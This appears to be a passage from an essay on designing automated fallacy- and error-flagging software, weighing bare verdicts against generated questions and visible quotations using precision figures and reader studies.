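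The developer would also need to restrict which questions the model may generate. "Could Dr Hale be biased?" can be asked about any expert, and under Walton's division of the burden of proof it does not count against the expert's claim until someone offers evidence of bias. Without such a limit, the flags could resemble the objections that Palod's model wrote against a correct integral.

A plain verdict still makes sense where the software is nearly always right. Simple multiplication shows that the staff cost in sentence (7) is wrong, but the MIT results suggest that readers may trust their own impression over a reliable verdict. The software should therefore show that 300 × £40 is £12,000 and correct the figure. But the general fallacy checker in the worked example has a precision of about 25%, far below the rough thresholds from the DeepMind data, so verdicts with reasons would probably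 do more harm than good. Those thresholds may not carry over exactly, because DeepMind's AI also judged some sentences to be accurate. Some of the harm from its mistakes may have been false reassurance, which a "verified" mark could cause but a flag on a single sentence would not.

The question and the quotation should be visible without a click, because few of Kim's participants opened a link. Even then, a question helps only readers who try to answer it. Someone in a hurry might pass over "Were loans already rising before January?" but stop at "unsupported step", so without the verdict, readers would probably ignore some correct flags.
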